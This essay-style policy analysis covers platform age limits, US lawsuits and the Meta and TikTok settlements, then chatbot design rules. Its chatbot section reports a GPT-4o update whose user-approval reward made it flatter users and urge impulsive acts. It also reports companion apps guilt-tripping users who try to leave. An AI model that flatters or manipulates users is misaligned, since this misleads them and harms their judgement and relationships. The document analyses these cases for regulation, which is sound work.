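Some of Dittmer's standards go beyond the evidence. She would end infinite scroll and autoplay and base feeds on users' stated preferences. The Netflix experiment gives some support for ending autoplay, but researchers have hardly tested infinite scroll by itself, and nobody has run a whole platform on stated preferences. Fixed standards also become outdated, whereas a general duty to assess risks covers features that legislators haven't thought of. The EU would do better to keep that duty and add binding rules for the features it understands, with a required evaluation after a year or two.

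### Age limits instead of design rules

Many governments have chosen to keep children off platforms altogether. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. SiliconANGLE counts more than 20 countries that have such limits or are preparing them. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that Britain has announced an age limit for under-16s.

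The KIDS Act combines an age limit with its design rules. Children under 13 would generally not be allowed their own account. At 13 and 14 they could use a "mini account" that a parent sets up, with limits on features, contacts and screen time. From 15 they could open an account without permission, and the design rules would protect them until 18.

The Commission also wants a common age limit to replace the different national ones. France passed a law in 2023 requiring parental consent for users under 15, but never brought it into force because it conflicted with EU law. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* records a non-binding vote for a higher limit of 16 and a ban on engagement-based recommender systems for minors.

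The Electronic Privacy Information Center wants governments to regulate design instead of banning children from platforms. Dittmer agrees, and calls the bans a quick fix. A ban doesn't change the feed for anyone over the age limit, so teenagers still get infinite scroll when they turn 16. It also deprives children of the benefits of platforms. Moderate users did best in the large Australian survey, though this doesn't prove that their use helped them.

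The case for bans is stronger than their critics usually admit. A ban takes a whole class of students off a platform at once, so it addresses the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured, in which students stay on a platform because their peers do. An off switch for autoplay doesn't address that trap. A ban also works even if regulators don't know which feature causes the harm, and Facebook seems to have harmed students before it had infinite scroll or autoplay.

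Both arguments depend on most children leaving the platforms. In Australia, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks of the ban, well above the number of Australian children old enough to be likely users. Many children must therefore have had several accounts, and the total doesn't measure how many children left. SiliconANGLE reports that some children seem to have found ways round the ban. A child who obeys while her friends stay is as isolated as one whose parents acted alone. It will be hard for the official evaluation to establish whether the ban works, because it took effect across the whole country at once.

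Australian children can still watch many videos without an account, and autoplay may still run when they do. In 2024 the government also announced plans for a digital duty of care, which suggests that it doesn't expect the age limit to be enough.

Age limits need age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared the EU's new age verification app to a shop that asks for proof of age before selling alcohol (Euronews, 2026). Unlike a shop assistant, who can see that a customer is 50, a platform usually has to check. Meineck (2026), in *EU-Kommission will Netz mit Alterskontrollen zupflastern*, criticises the draft KIDS Act for spreading such checks across much of the internet. The draft would also make adults who set up a child's account prove that they are the child's legal guardians.

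Design rules can create the same problem. The KIDS Act's design rules would apply to every user unless the company had established that the user was over 18. A company that wanted to keep endless feeds for adults would therefore have a reason to check everyone's age. Governments could avoid these checks by applying a rule to all users, as the Digital Fairness Act would with its off switch. But they would then have to justify the rule for adults too, and would probably have to settle for a milder one.

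## American lawsuits and settlements over defective design

Americans who say a platform has harmed them can sue without waiting for Congress to create a duty of care. Judges developed one over many decades of lawsuits about carriages, machines and medicines, and it covers most businesses that could foreseeably injure somebody. Such lawsuits can change a product without any official writing a standard. A ladder maker that has paid damages for a few injuries will probably fit stronger rungs, and its competitors may do the same before anyone sues them.

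### What a plaintiff has to prove

A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would, and it must pay if its carelessness causes harm. Failure to warn is a narrower claim that the company knew or should have known of a danger that users wouldn't recognise, and didn't tell them. A company can meet its duty to warn by giving a good warning, without changing the product.

A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. Courts use two tests to identify design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in normal or foreseeable use. A steering wheel that comes off in a bend fails this test. Autoplay might pass, because anyone can see what it does, though a parent may not expect it to keep a child awake.

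Under the risk-utility test, courts decide whether the dangers of a design outweigh its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design the maker could have used. A jury considering autoplay would weigh lost sleep against convenience and ask what would have happened if the company had left the feature off by default.

California lets plaintiffs use either test. Under the second, a plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Dittmer wants European law to put a similar burden on platforms. But both tests were made for products, and judges have disagreed about whether a platform is a product, so plaintiffs often rely on negligence, which covers careless conduct of any kind.

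### Putting numbers on reasonable care

In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of taking a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under his test, leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

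Suppose that redesigning a feed costs $2 per user a year. Without the redesign, each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of serious harm, which costs $50,000. The expected harm is $50,000 ÷ 10,000, or $5 per user, so a company that saves the $2 is negligent. The answer changes with the probability:

| Yearly chance of serious harm | Expected harm per user | Is leaving out the $2 redesign negligent? |
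|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $10 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 | Yes |
| 1 in 25,000 | $2 | Borderline |
| 1 in 50,000 | $1 | No |

Expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how much harm a feed does, since researchers still dispute whether social media has any average effect on well-being. The redesign is also worth $5 per user only if it prevents all the harm. If it prevented only 30%, it would be worth $1.50, less than the $2 burden, and the company could reasonably leave it out. The burden may also be larger than $2, because it includes any enjoyment that users lose.

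Juries rarely do this calculation. The judge usually asks them what a reasonably careful company would have done. But the formula shows what they would need to know. It also shows why table saws are an easier case than feeds, since hospitals count the people who lose fingers, but nobody has a reliable estimate of P, the probability of harm, for infinite scroll.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

A young woman in Los Angeles sued Meta and Google's YouTube, saying that she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Her case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what many similar lawsuits are worth. It went to the jury as a negligence case, so the jurors didn't apply either of the design defect tests. Put simply, they had to answer four questions about each company:

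1. Was it negligent in designing or running its platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming her?
3. Did it fail to warn adequately of a danger to minors that it knew or should have known about?
4. Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud, which would allow extra damages as a punishment?

The jury answered yes to all four questions for both companies. In a California civil trial, nine of the 12 jurors are enough for a verdict. The jury awarded about $6 million in damages, half of it punitive. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, which makes Meta's share about $4.2 million and YouTube's about $1.8 million.

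Such a sum is trivial for either company, but if all of the roughly 2,400 pending lawsuits that Stanciuc counted ended in a similar award, the total would be $14.4 billion. Many of those plaintiffs may have weaker cases, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

The verdict is vague as a design rule. The jurors found the platforms negligent as a whole and didn't name a feature, so Meta can't tell whether turning off autoplay for children would protect it in another lawsuit. The jurors also had to decide what caused one person's illness. A feed could seriously harm one teenager even if its average effect were close to zero, but nobody can observe how she would have been without it.

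The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days. A higher court could still overturn the verdict if it reads Section 230 more broadly than the trial judge did.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking New Mexico's consumer protection law. QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026) calls this a "rounding error" for a company worth $1.5 trillion; the sum is 0.025% of that value.

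| | Los Angeles | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | One user | The state |
| Defendants | Meta and YouTube | Meta |
| Main issue | Whether careless design and missing warnings harmed her | Whether Meta misled residents or treated them unfairly |
| Basis of the award | Her injury, plus punishment | A penalty for each violation |

New Mexico didn't have to prove what made any particular child ill. Its law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million penalty corresponds to at least 75,000 violations. A state can therefore win far more than an injured user. But a verdict about deception has less bearing on design, because a company can stop misleading people by telling the truth about a feature and keeping it.

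New Mexico therefore also argued that Meta's platforms are a public nuisance, a legal idea courts have applied to contaminated water and lead paint. A judge who agrees can order the company to remove the harmful condition. Attorney General Raúl Torrez planned to ask for real age verification, changes to the algorithm and an independent monitor, according to Gettysburg Connection's *Two verdicts in two days*. Keller (2026) reports in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that the state has won a series of cases against Meta, including a $25 billion judgment over data privacy.

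School districts are suing too, mostly over the cost of dealing with pupils' problems. In May 2026, Google, TikTok, Snap and Meta settled the first federal test case brought by a district. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, expects the next one, from Tucson, to go to trial in January 2027.

### What Meta agreed with the states

In August 2026 California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland on behalf of a much larger group of states. According to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), the states accused Meta of deceiving the public about risks, using features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. Fortune (2026) reports that the features they challenged included infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, likes, and filters that alter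 a user's appearance.

The four states wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties. In the second week, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement is a consent judgment, which a court can enforce like any other order. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes each of its terms.

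Meta must pay at least $12.19 billion over ten years. Most of this comes in yearly instalments, but it includes $75 million for the states' legal costs and $459 million to settle separate claims dating from the Cambridge Analytica affair. Meta may have to pay another $5.02 billion, depending on what its rivals do, for a maximum of $17.21 billion. Some reports give about $18 billion, a total that AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reaches by including a separate agreement with Texas.

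The main terms on design apply to users aged 13 to 17:

| Subject | Basic rule | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Meta's apps | Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messaging and settings stay open |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays in the school year | Security notices; during school hours, messages too |
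| Pauses | At 60 and 90 minutes a day, plus a notice after 15 minutes without a break | Meta decides how to improve them |
| Like counts | Hidden | A supervising parent can restore them |
| Feed | Meta must offer a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows | The personalised feed remains unless the teenager or a parent switches |
| Autoplay | Meta must offer an off switch that is easy to find | Parents can require autoplay to stay off |

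Meta must also block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The main product changes are due between late December 2026 and late February 2027, so their effects are still unknown.

The daily limit is stricter than the screen-time tools that the European Commission criticised, because a teenager can't dismiss it. Only a supervising parent can raise it, and Meta must add up the time a teenager spends on different accounts. A teenager who has spent two hours on short clips may still watch a 25-minute video, which is exempt from the limit. To prevent workarounds, Meta may not suggest that video, and short clips strung together don't qualify for the exemption.

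The night rule is weaker than it looks because it stops notifications at 10 p.m. but leaves the feed available until midnight. A 15-year-old who scrolls until then and gets up at seven for school gets at most seven hours' sleep. Evidence of harm is clearer for sleep than for general well-being, so restricting the feed in the two hours before midnight may matter more than restricting it in the six hours after.

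These rules work only if Meta knows who is a teenager. Within a year it must estimate or verify the age of every user in the participating states. If it uses a commercial method, at most 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds may pass as adults. If it uses its own methods, the limits are initially 7% and 14%. The targets don't limit how many adults are mistaken for teenagers, so a very strict system could meet them by treating many adults as teenagers until they proved their age. Users whose age Meta hasn't assessed within 14 days of opening an account count as teenagers, whatever age they give.

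An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with access to its staff, systems and raw data. Meta and a committee of attorneys general must both approve the auditor, though Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough* incorrectly says that someone other than the company will make the choice. Joint approval is still better than the EU's system, where the company chooses alone. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but may reject the auditor's specific recommendations. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who welcomes the checks but expects the public to see little of the data, because the states must keep audit reports confidential.

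### The money that depends on rivals

Meta agreed to tighter limits if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent ones, through a settlement, a law or their own audited commitments. Each Meta app would then have a 60-minute daily limit within the overall two-hour limit, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The obligations would last ten years instead of five. To collect the extra $5.02 billion, the states would also have to secure comparable payments from the most profitable rivals.

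This tries to solve the problem of the two video apps with autoplay, where a company that drops the feature alone loses users to the other. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) likewise argues that teenagers who reach the company's limits on one app "simply move to another". If so, the first version of the settlement may mostly shift teenagers' time to TikTok rather than reduce it. Legislators in Australia, the UK and the EU have tried to avoid this by writing rules for a whole industry.

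Keller finds no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. The nearest parallel may be the 1998 tobacco settlement, under which 46 states could lose part of their payments unless they passed laws requiring cigarette companies outside the deal to set money aside. But those laws imposed a cost on those companies, while Meta's deal rewards states for changing how rival products work.

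The arrangement gives an attorney general a reason to sue TikTok or YouTube that is unrelated to the strength of the case. It also favours Meta's version of the rules, because an official who thinks that stopping infinite scroll would do more good than a daily limit gets no bonus for securing that change.

### TikTok's settlement with Alabama

TikTok settled with Alabama a month later, shortly before a trial. Everett (2026), in *AG Steve Marshall claims third Big Tech scalp of 2026*, reports a payment of up to $300 million. According to Keller, TikTok pays $116.2 million up front and the other $183.8 million only if enough other attorneys general settle with the company.

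| | Meta and the states | TikTok and Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payment | $12.19 billion | $116.2 million |
| Conditional payment | $5.02 billion | $183.8 million |
| Condition | Rivals accept similar rules and payments | Enough other states settle with TikTok |

Alabama therefore gains if other states accept a deal with TikTok, whether or not that deal is good for their teenagers. Alabama is also part of the Meta settlement, so it would gain if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all accepted rules equivalent to Meta's.

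TikTok's and Meta's product changes look alike, and some of the wording is identical. *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal* (Mallon, 2026) describes two-hour daily limits, overnight curfews and an end to the customised "For You" page for the state's teenagers. Ending that page would go further than Meta's optional chronological feed. But Keller, who read the agreement closely, considers TikTok's commitments "pretty weak" compared with Meta's, so the headline terms are a poor guide to what TikTok must do. If other states copy weak terms, TikTok might not count as having adopted equivalent rules, in which case Meta's later night block and extra payments would never take effect.

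### What the settlements leave to parents, and leave alone

The states attacked infinite scroll, among other features, but Meta can keep it. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't address it. The pauses are a partial substitute. Experiments with prompts after 15 minutes have mostly compared one prompt with another, so they don't show how much time Meta's version will save. Meta must give the auditor figures on how the pauses perform, which could help show this if outsiders were allowed to see them.

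Meetali Jain, who runs the litigation group Tech Justice Law, complains that the settlement relies too much on parental controls and leaves the default algorithms unchanged. She is right about the feed and autoplay, which stay as they are until somebody changes them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2% of young users adopted some safety tools, and that fewer than 1% of young American users were under parental supervision. At that rate, letting parents switch off autoplay would affect very few teenagers.

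The same figures make Jain's criticism much weaker for the daily limit and the like counts. Those protections are on by default and stay on unless a parent removes them. If supervision stays as rare as it is now, almost every teenager whom Meta identifies will keep them. Holly Grosshans of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media praises this "safety-by-default" approach in an interview for *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), but accepts that the deal isn't perfect.

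Other critics think the sums are too small to change the business. The Center for Digital Democracy calculates in *Meta settlement reaches the features, not the engine* that $17 billion over ten years amounts to about ten days of Meta's profit each year. Meta owes this money whatever it builds next, so the payment gives it no reason to build something safer. The threat of further lawsuits does give it a reason, and individuals and school districts can still sue. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expects that Meta may succeed in pushing the industry towards strict age checks but won't stop the other lawsuits this way.

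Torrez, whose state did not join the settlement, considers it weaker than what New Mexico won in court, according to Fortune (2026). A judge can impose terms that a company would never accept in negotiations. But Meta can appeal such an order, whereas it has agreed to the settlement and must start carrying it out now.

### Whether states may bargain for what they could not enact

Keller's main objection is that settlements let governments obtain results that would be unconstitutional if a law required them, without public oversight or any chance for users to challenge the terms. The timing of Meta's agreement supports her objection, since the judge signed it on 26 August, the same day the parties asked for approval. By contrast, a federal agency writing a safety standard normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments first. It must then be able to defend its reasons in court,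 as the long fight over airbags showed.

In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, the law professor Jeff Kosseff (2026) calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials press a middleman to restrict speech they couldn't restrict themselves. His best example is the settlement's term on hiding like counts, because the Ninth Circuit blocked a similar rule in California. He also objects to the requirement that Meta reduce teenagers' exposure to subjects such as gambling and "risky stunts", and argues that age checks threaten adults' right to speak anonymously. The rule on risky stunts plainly regulates content, even though the states sued over design.

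Defenders of the settlement can answer that Meta agreed to it freely, as the judgment states. Kosseff replies that Meta had warned it could face up to $1.4 trillion in liability, and that the company can't give away its users' rights in any case. He compares the settlement to a 2024 Supreme Court case in which New York's financial regulator had allegedly threatened companies for doing business with the National Rifle Association.

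The comparison is only partly convincing. The states made their threat openly, in a court that could reject it. The judge had already examined their consumer protection claims and let many of them go ahead, in an order available from FindLaw. Any company that settles a strong legal claim does so under pressure, and few people would want to forbid such settlements. Kosseff's point about users is harder to answer. No lawyer in the settlement talks represented teenagers who want to read about gambling addiction or adults who don't want to show identification.

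Some of the terms would also be constitutional as laws. The Ninth Circuit let California make minors' accounts private by default, and Davila has let the state restrict personalised feeds for now. No higher court has ruled on a two-hour limit, but it would be easier to defend than a content rule because it doesn't depend on what anyone posts.

The 1998 tobacco settlement, which banned most outdoor cigarette advertising, is again a precedent. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts had violated the First Amendment by restricting outdoor advertisements for cigars and smokeless tobacco near schools and playgrounds. So the tobacco companies had agreed by contract to give up a kind of speech that the state couldn't simply ban. But that speech was their own advertising, whereas much of what Meta agreed to limit is other people's speech.

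Supporters also draw legal conclusions that the agreement doesn't support. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues that by asking the court to approve these protections, Meta admits that law enforcers can regulate design, but the judgment states that Meta admits nothing and that its terms set no standard of care. Only ten weeks later, Meta sued California over its ban on personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, has a better argument when he says that "the prospect of paying real money works", since Congress had required none of these changes.

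### Courts and regulators as makers of rules

Courts have kept up with the regulators here, although critics often call them slow. The states sued Meta in October 2023 and had an enforceable agreement in August 2026. The European Commission opened its investigation of the company in May 2024 and still has no final decision on addictive design. Courts also compensate victims, which regulators seldom do, and they can force a company to hand over documents. The figures on how few children use safety tools became public this way. A settlement cuts that process short, so Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, never had to face cross-examination in the states' trial.

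Courts are worse than regulators at writing design rules. Each jury decides one plaintiff's case, and two juries may hear the same evidence about the same feature and reach opposite results, so a company could lose in Los Angeles and win in Ohio without changing the feature. A regulator can choose one test, apply it to every company and revise it when new evidence appears. It can also act before anyone gets hurt, whereas a court normally waits for an injury.

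The settlements let lawyers for the states set design rules as a regulator would. The lawyers chose a threshold of 22 minutes for long videos and a midnight start for the night block, without having to publish evidence for either. Most attorneys general are elected, so voters can hold them to account, but voters have no say over the officials from other states who negotiated the terms. The rules also vary by state. Texas made its own deal, Florida is still in court, New Mexico is enforcing its own judgments, and Alabama has terms with TikTok that other states lack.

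American car law combines federal standards with lawsuits by injured people. The lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to look for dangers that no official has noticed, and the standards mean that juries don't have to work out for themselves how a car should be designed. For platforms, the United States has so far relied mainly on lawsuits. The states could negotiate the right to publish the auditor's figures on pauses, time limits and age checks, which would give whoever later writes a standard some data to start from.

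## Design rules for AI chatbots

A platform shows people what other users have posted, but an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its own replies using a language model, software that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The line between design and content is therefore harder to draw for chatbots. An inspector can check whether autoplay is off without watching a video, but has to read a chatbot's replies to find out whether it flatters people.

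A chatbot company also has more responsibility for its chatbot's replies than a platform has for its users' posts. Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what users write, but no other user writes a chatbot's replies. *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) cites Air Canada, which had to keep a promise made by its customer service chatbot.

### Features a rule could cover

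Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, define AI companions as chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging conversations. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, worked with a law clinic at Sciences Po to test three of them: Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) attributes the feeling of a relationship to the chatbots' memory, mirroring of the user's emotions, human-like design and constant availability.

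General chatbots can have all of these features too. In its *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services sees no meaningful policy distinction between the two kinds of chatbot. The documented emotional harms affected both adults and minors, mostly people who wanted intimacy or mental health support.

| Design choice | What a rule could require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
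| Training on user approval | A test for flattery before each release | Someone must define flattery |
| Simulated affection | No claims to love or miss a minor | A warm tone may have the same effect |
| Memory | Off by default for minors | The chatbot may lose track of a child's suicidal thoughts |
| Prompts to keep talking | No appeals to stay after a goodbye | Useful follow-up questions also prolong a conversation |
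| Replies to a user in crisis | A minimum pass rate in scripted conversations | Real conversations are longer and less clear |

Replies to users in crisis are probably the easiest to test. A laboratory can simulate the same suicidal teenager a thousand times and count how often the chatbot suggests a helpline. But long conversations can still be unsafe even if single replies have a high pass rate. If each reply is safe 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 200 is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The real risk may be higher because, according to the findings in *S. 4199*, a US Senate bill on chatbots, safeguards weaken as conversations get longer.

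### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, software rates the model's replies using several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The model then becomes more likely to write replies that score well.

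The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These are often useful, but people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had kept flattery in check. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen, if the score is the main signal plus a weight times user approval:

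| | Main signal | Approval | Score with weight 0.2 | Score with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.50 |

Training favours flattery once the weight passes 0.5. The formula resembles the one for ranking posts. However, an engineer can reset a feed's weights at any time, whereas training changes the model itself.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because users had responded well. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according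 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The episode is good evidence that a change in training can quickly alter how a chatbot treats people. It doesn't show how much harm followed, because OpenAI gave no figures for the increase in flattery or its effects on users. It also shows that requiring companies to release updates in stages isn't enough on its own. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group, but it measured whether people liked the replies, and using that measure was part of the problem. A rule would have to require a separate test for flattery. OpenAI promised to add one and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, but a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead.

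### Evidence on dependence

Many children use chatbots for more than homework. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used a general chatbot or similar tool at least weekly, while the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. Of the children that age who used such tools, 14% said they confided in them. Children can confide in a chatbot without depending on it, and some of these children may have had nobody better to ask.

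Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment in 2025 with 981 adults, who used ChatGPT by text or voice. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topics, not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have talked to it more.

Evidence on single features is stronger. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. More than a third of the replies tried to stop the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty. In experiments, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly because the replies made them curious or angry. One of the apps used none of these tactics, so a company can build a companion that lets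 people leave. A ban on guilt-tripping someone who has said goodbye would be specific enough to test.

Flattery may also harm people outside the conversation. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. Any harm to the other person in the quarrel is an externality. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether friendships ended. The Virginia report describes the scientific evidence on minors as limited.

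### The EU AI Act as product law

The AI Act follows the European product model and sorts AI by risk:

1. It bans a few practices, including some kinds of manipulation.
2. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Providers must manage risks, keep technical records and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the law before release. As with other products, following official standards brings a presumption of conformity.
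3. It requires some other systems, including chatbots, to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.
4. It places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful.

Product law suits a hiring tool fairly well because the tool has a stated purpose, and an assessor can check whether it treats similar applicants alike. A general chatbot may write code for one person and advise another on a divorce, and no list of tests could cover everything people ask. The same model can therefore be classed as high-risk when an employer uses it to screen applicants, but not when a lonely teenager uses it as a friend.

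Many chatbots have only a duty of disclosure under the EU's AI Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, points out that they must also obey the ban on purposefully manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. That ban would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI didn't intend the flattery.

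Therapy chatbots fit the classes particularly badly. *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) reports that the European Commission's first review of the Act's lists, in May 2026, flagged self-help therapy chatbots for monitoring but proposed no amendments. Better evidence is also hard to gather. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* warns that a clinical study of a chatbot's harms would legally make the chatbot a medical device, with all the approvals that requires. The think tank also expects enforcement to be hard because much of the harm happens in private conversations and outside the uses the company intended.

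Frequent updates also make chatbots hard to certify. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so a certificate for the first version would have meant little by the fifth. Standards take longer than that to write. In 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready.

Product law could still help with general chatbots if regulators tested dangerous situations rather than whole products. Car regulators already do this by testing a few types of crash that kill many people. A chatbot standard could start with suicidal users, long conversations and flattery. Regulators would need to keep some test conversations secret and change them often, so that companies couldn't train a model just to pass the tests, the way Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests.

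### What the two European proposals would add

Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act covers both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes the main duties. Companies would have to:

- avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- stop reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it
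- assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though small firms would not have to do the monitoring
- make chatbots inside social networks, video services and games easy to opt out of, and neither switch them on automatically nor display them prominently.

Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The memory rule is the easiest to check. An inspector can tell a chatbot her dog's name one day and ask for it the next. The safety exception makes this harder. A chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts overnight could give dangerous advice the next day, but remembering them means storing some of the most sensitive things the child has said.

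The rule on dependency has no comparable test. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that tells a lonely child it missed her, promises always to be there and encourages her to come back. No single message looks harmful, but after several months she may rely on it instead of on people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A company could randomly give some users a less affectionate version and compare the groups' friendships and chatbot use after several months, but under the proposal companies would need to predict the result before release.

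Roeingh also objects that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover model training, which can produce a warm, agreeable manner without any separate feature. Leaving out training would be reasonable in a performance standard, but such a standard needs a measurable result, and nobody has yet agreed on one for emotional dependency.

The Commission proposed a minimum age for social media but took a different approach to chatbots. In *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, members of the European Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well, unless parents agree. Galissaire explains that the authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce the chatbot duties, while those responsible for the Digital Services Act would deal with platforms. A chatbot inside Instagram could involve both sets of authorities.

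Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act also covers "certain AI interactions", and Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the main remedy is again an off switch. This works less well for a chatbot than for autoplay, which is a separate setting. A chatbot may express affection in every reply, so the company would have to provide a second, plainer style. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, based on reports of a leaked draft, mentions specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships and rules for AI shopping agents.

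The Act's general ban on manipulative interfaces may matter more. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the ban would apply to any business with an online interface, whereas the similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. It would therefore cover a companion app that doesn't host users' posts.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written specifically for companion chatbots, although New York had already required some safeguards. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give human-like responses, meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general chatbot may therefore qualify, but customer service bots don't.

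Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a procedure for preventing suicidal content, which includes referring users in danger to a crisis service. For users they know to be minors, they must take steps against sexually explicit material. They must also remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

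The crisis procedure and the reports are the strongest parts of the law. The three-hour reminder is weak, because a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night never has to see it. Legislators also dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot. That provision would have come closer to a rule on engagement.

Congress has considered several bills with different approaches:

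- The CHATBOT Act of April 2026 would let parents adjust their children's chatbots.
- The US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), in its amended text, would require age verification and disclosures.
- A House bill of July 2026 would require companies to turn off harmful design features for minors and regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence, according to Whitford (2026), in *Tailored design, privacy rules drive latest US chatbot bill*.

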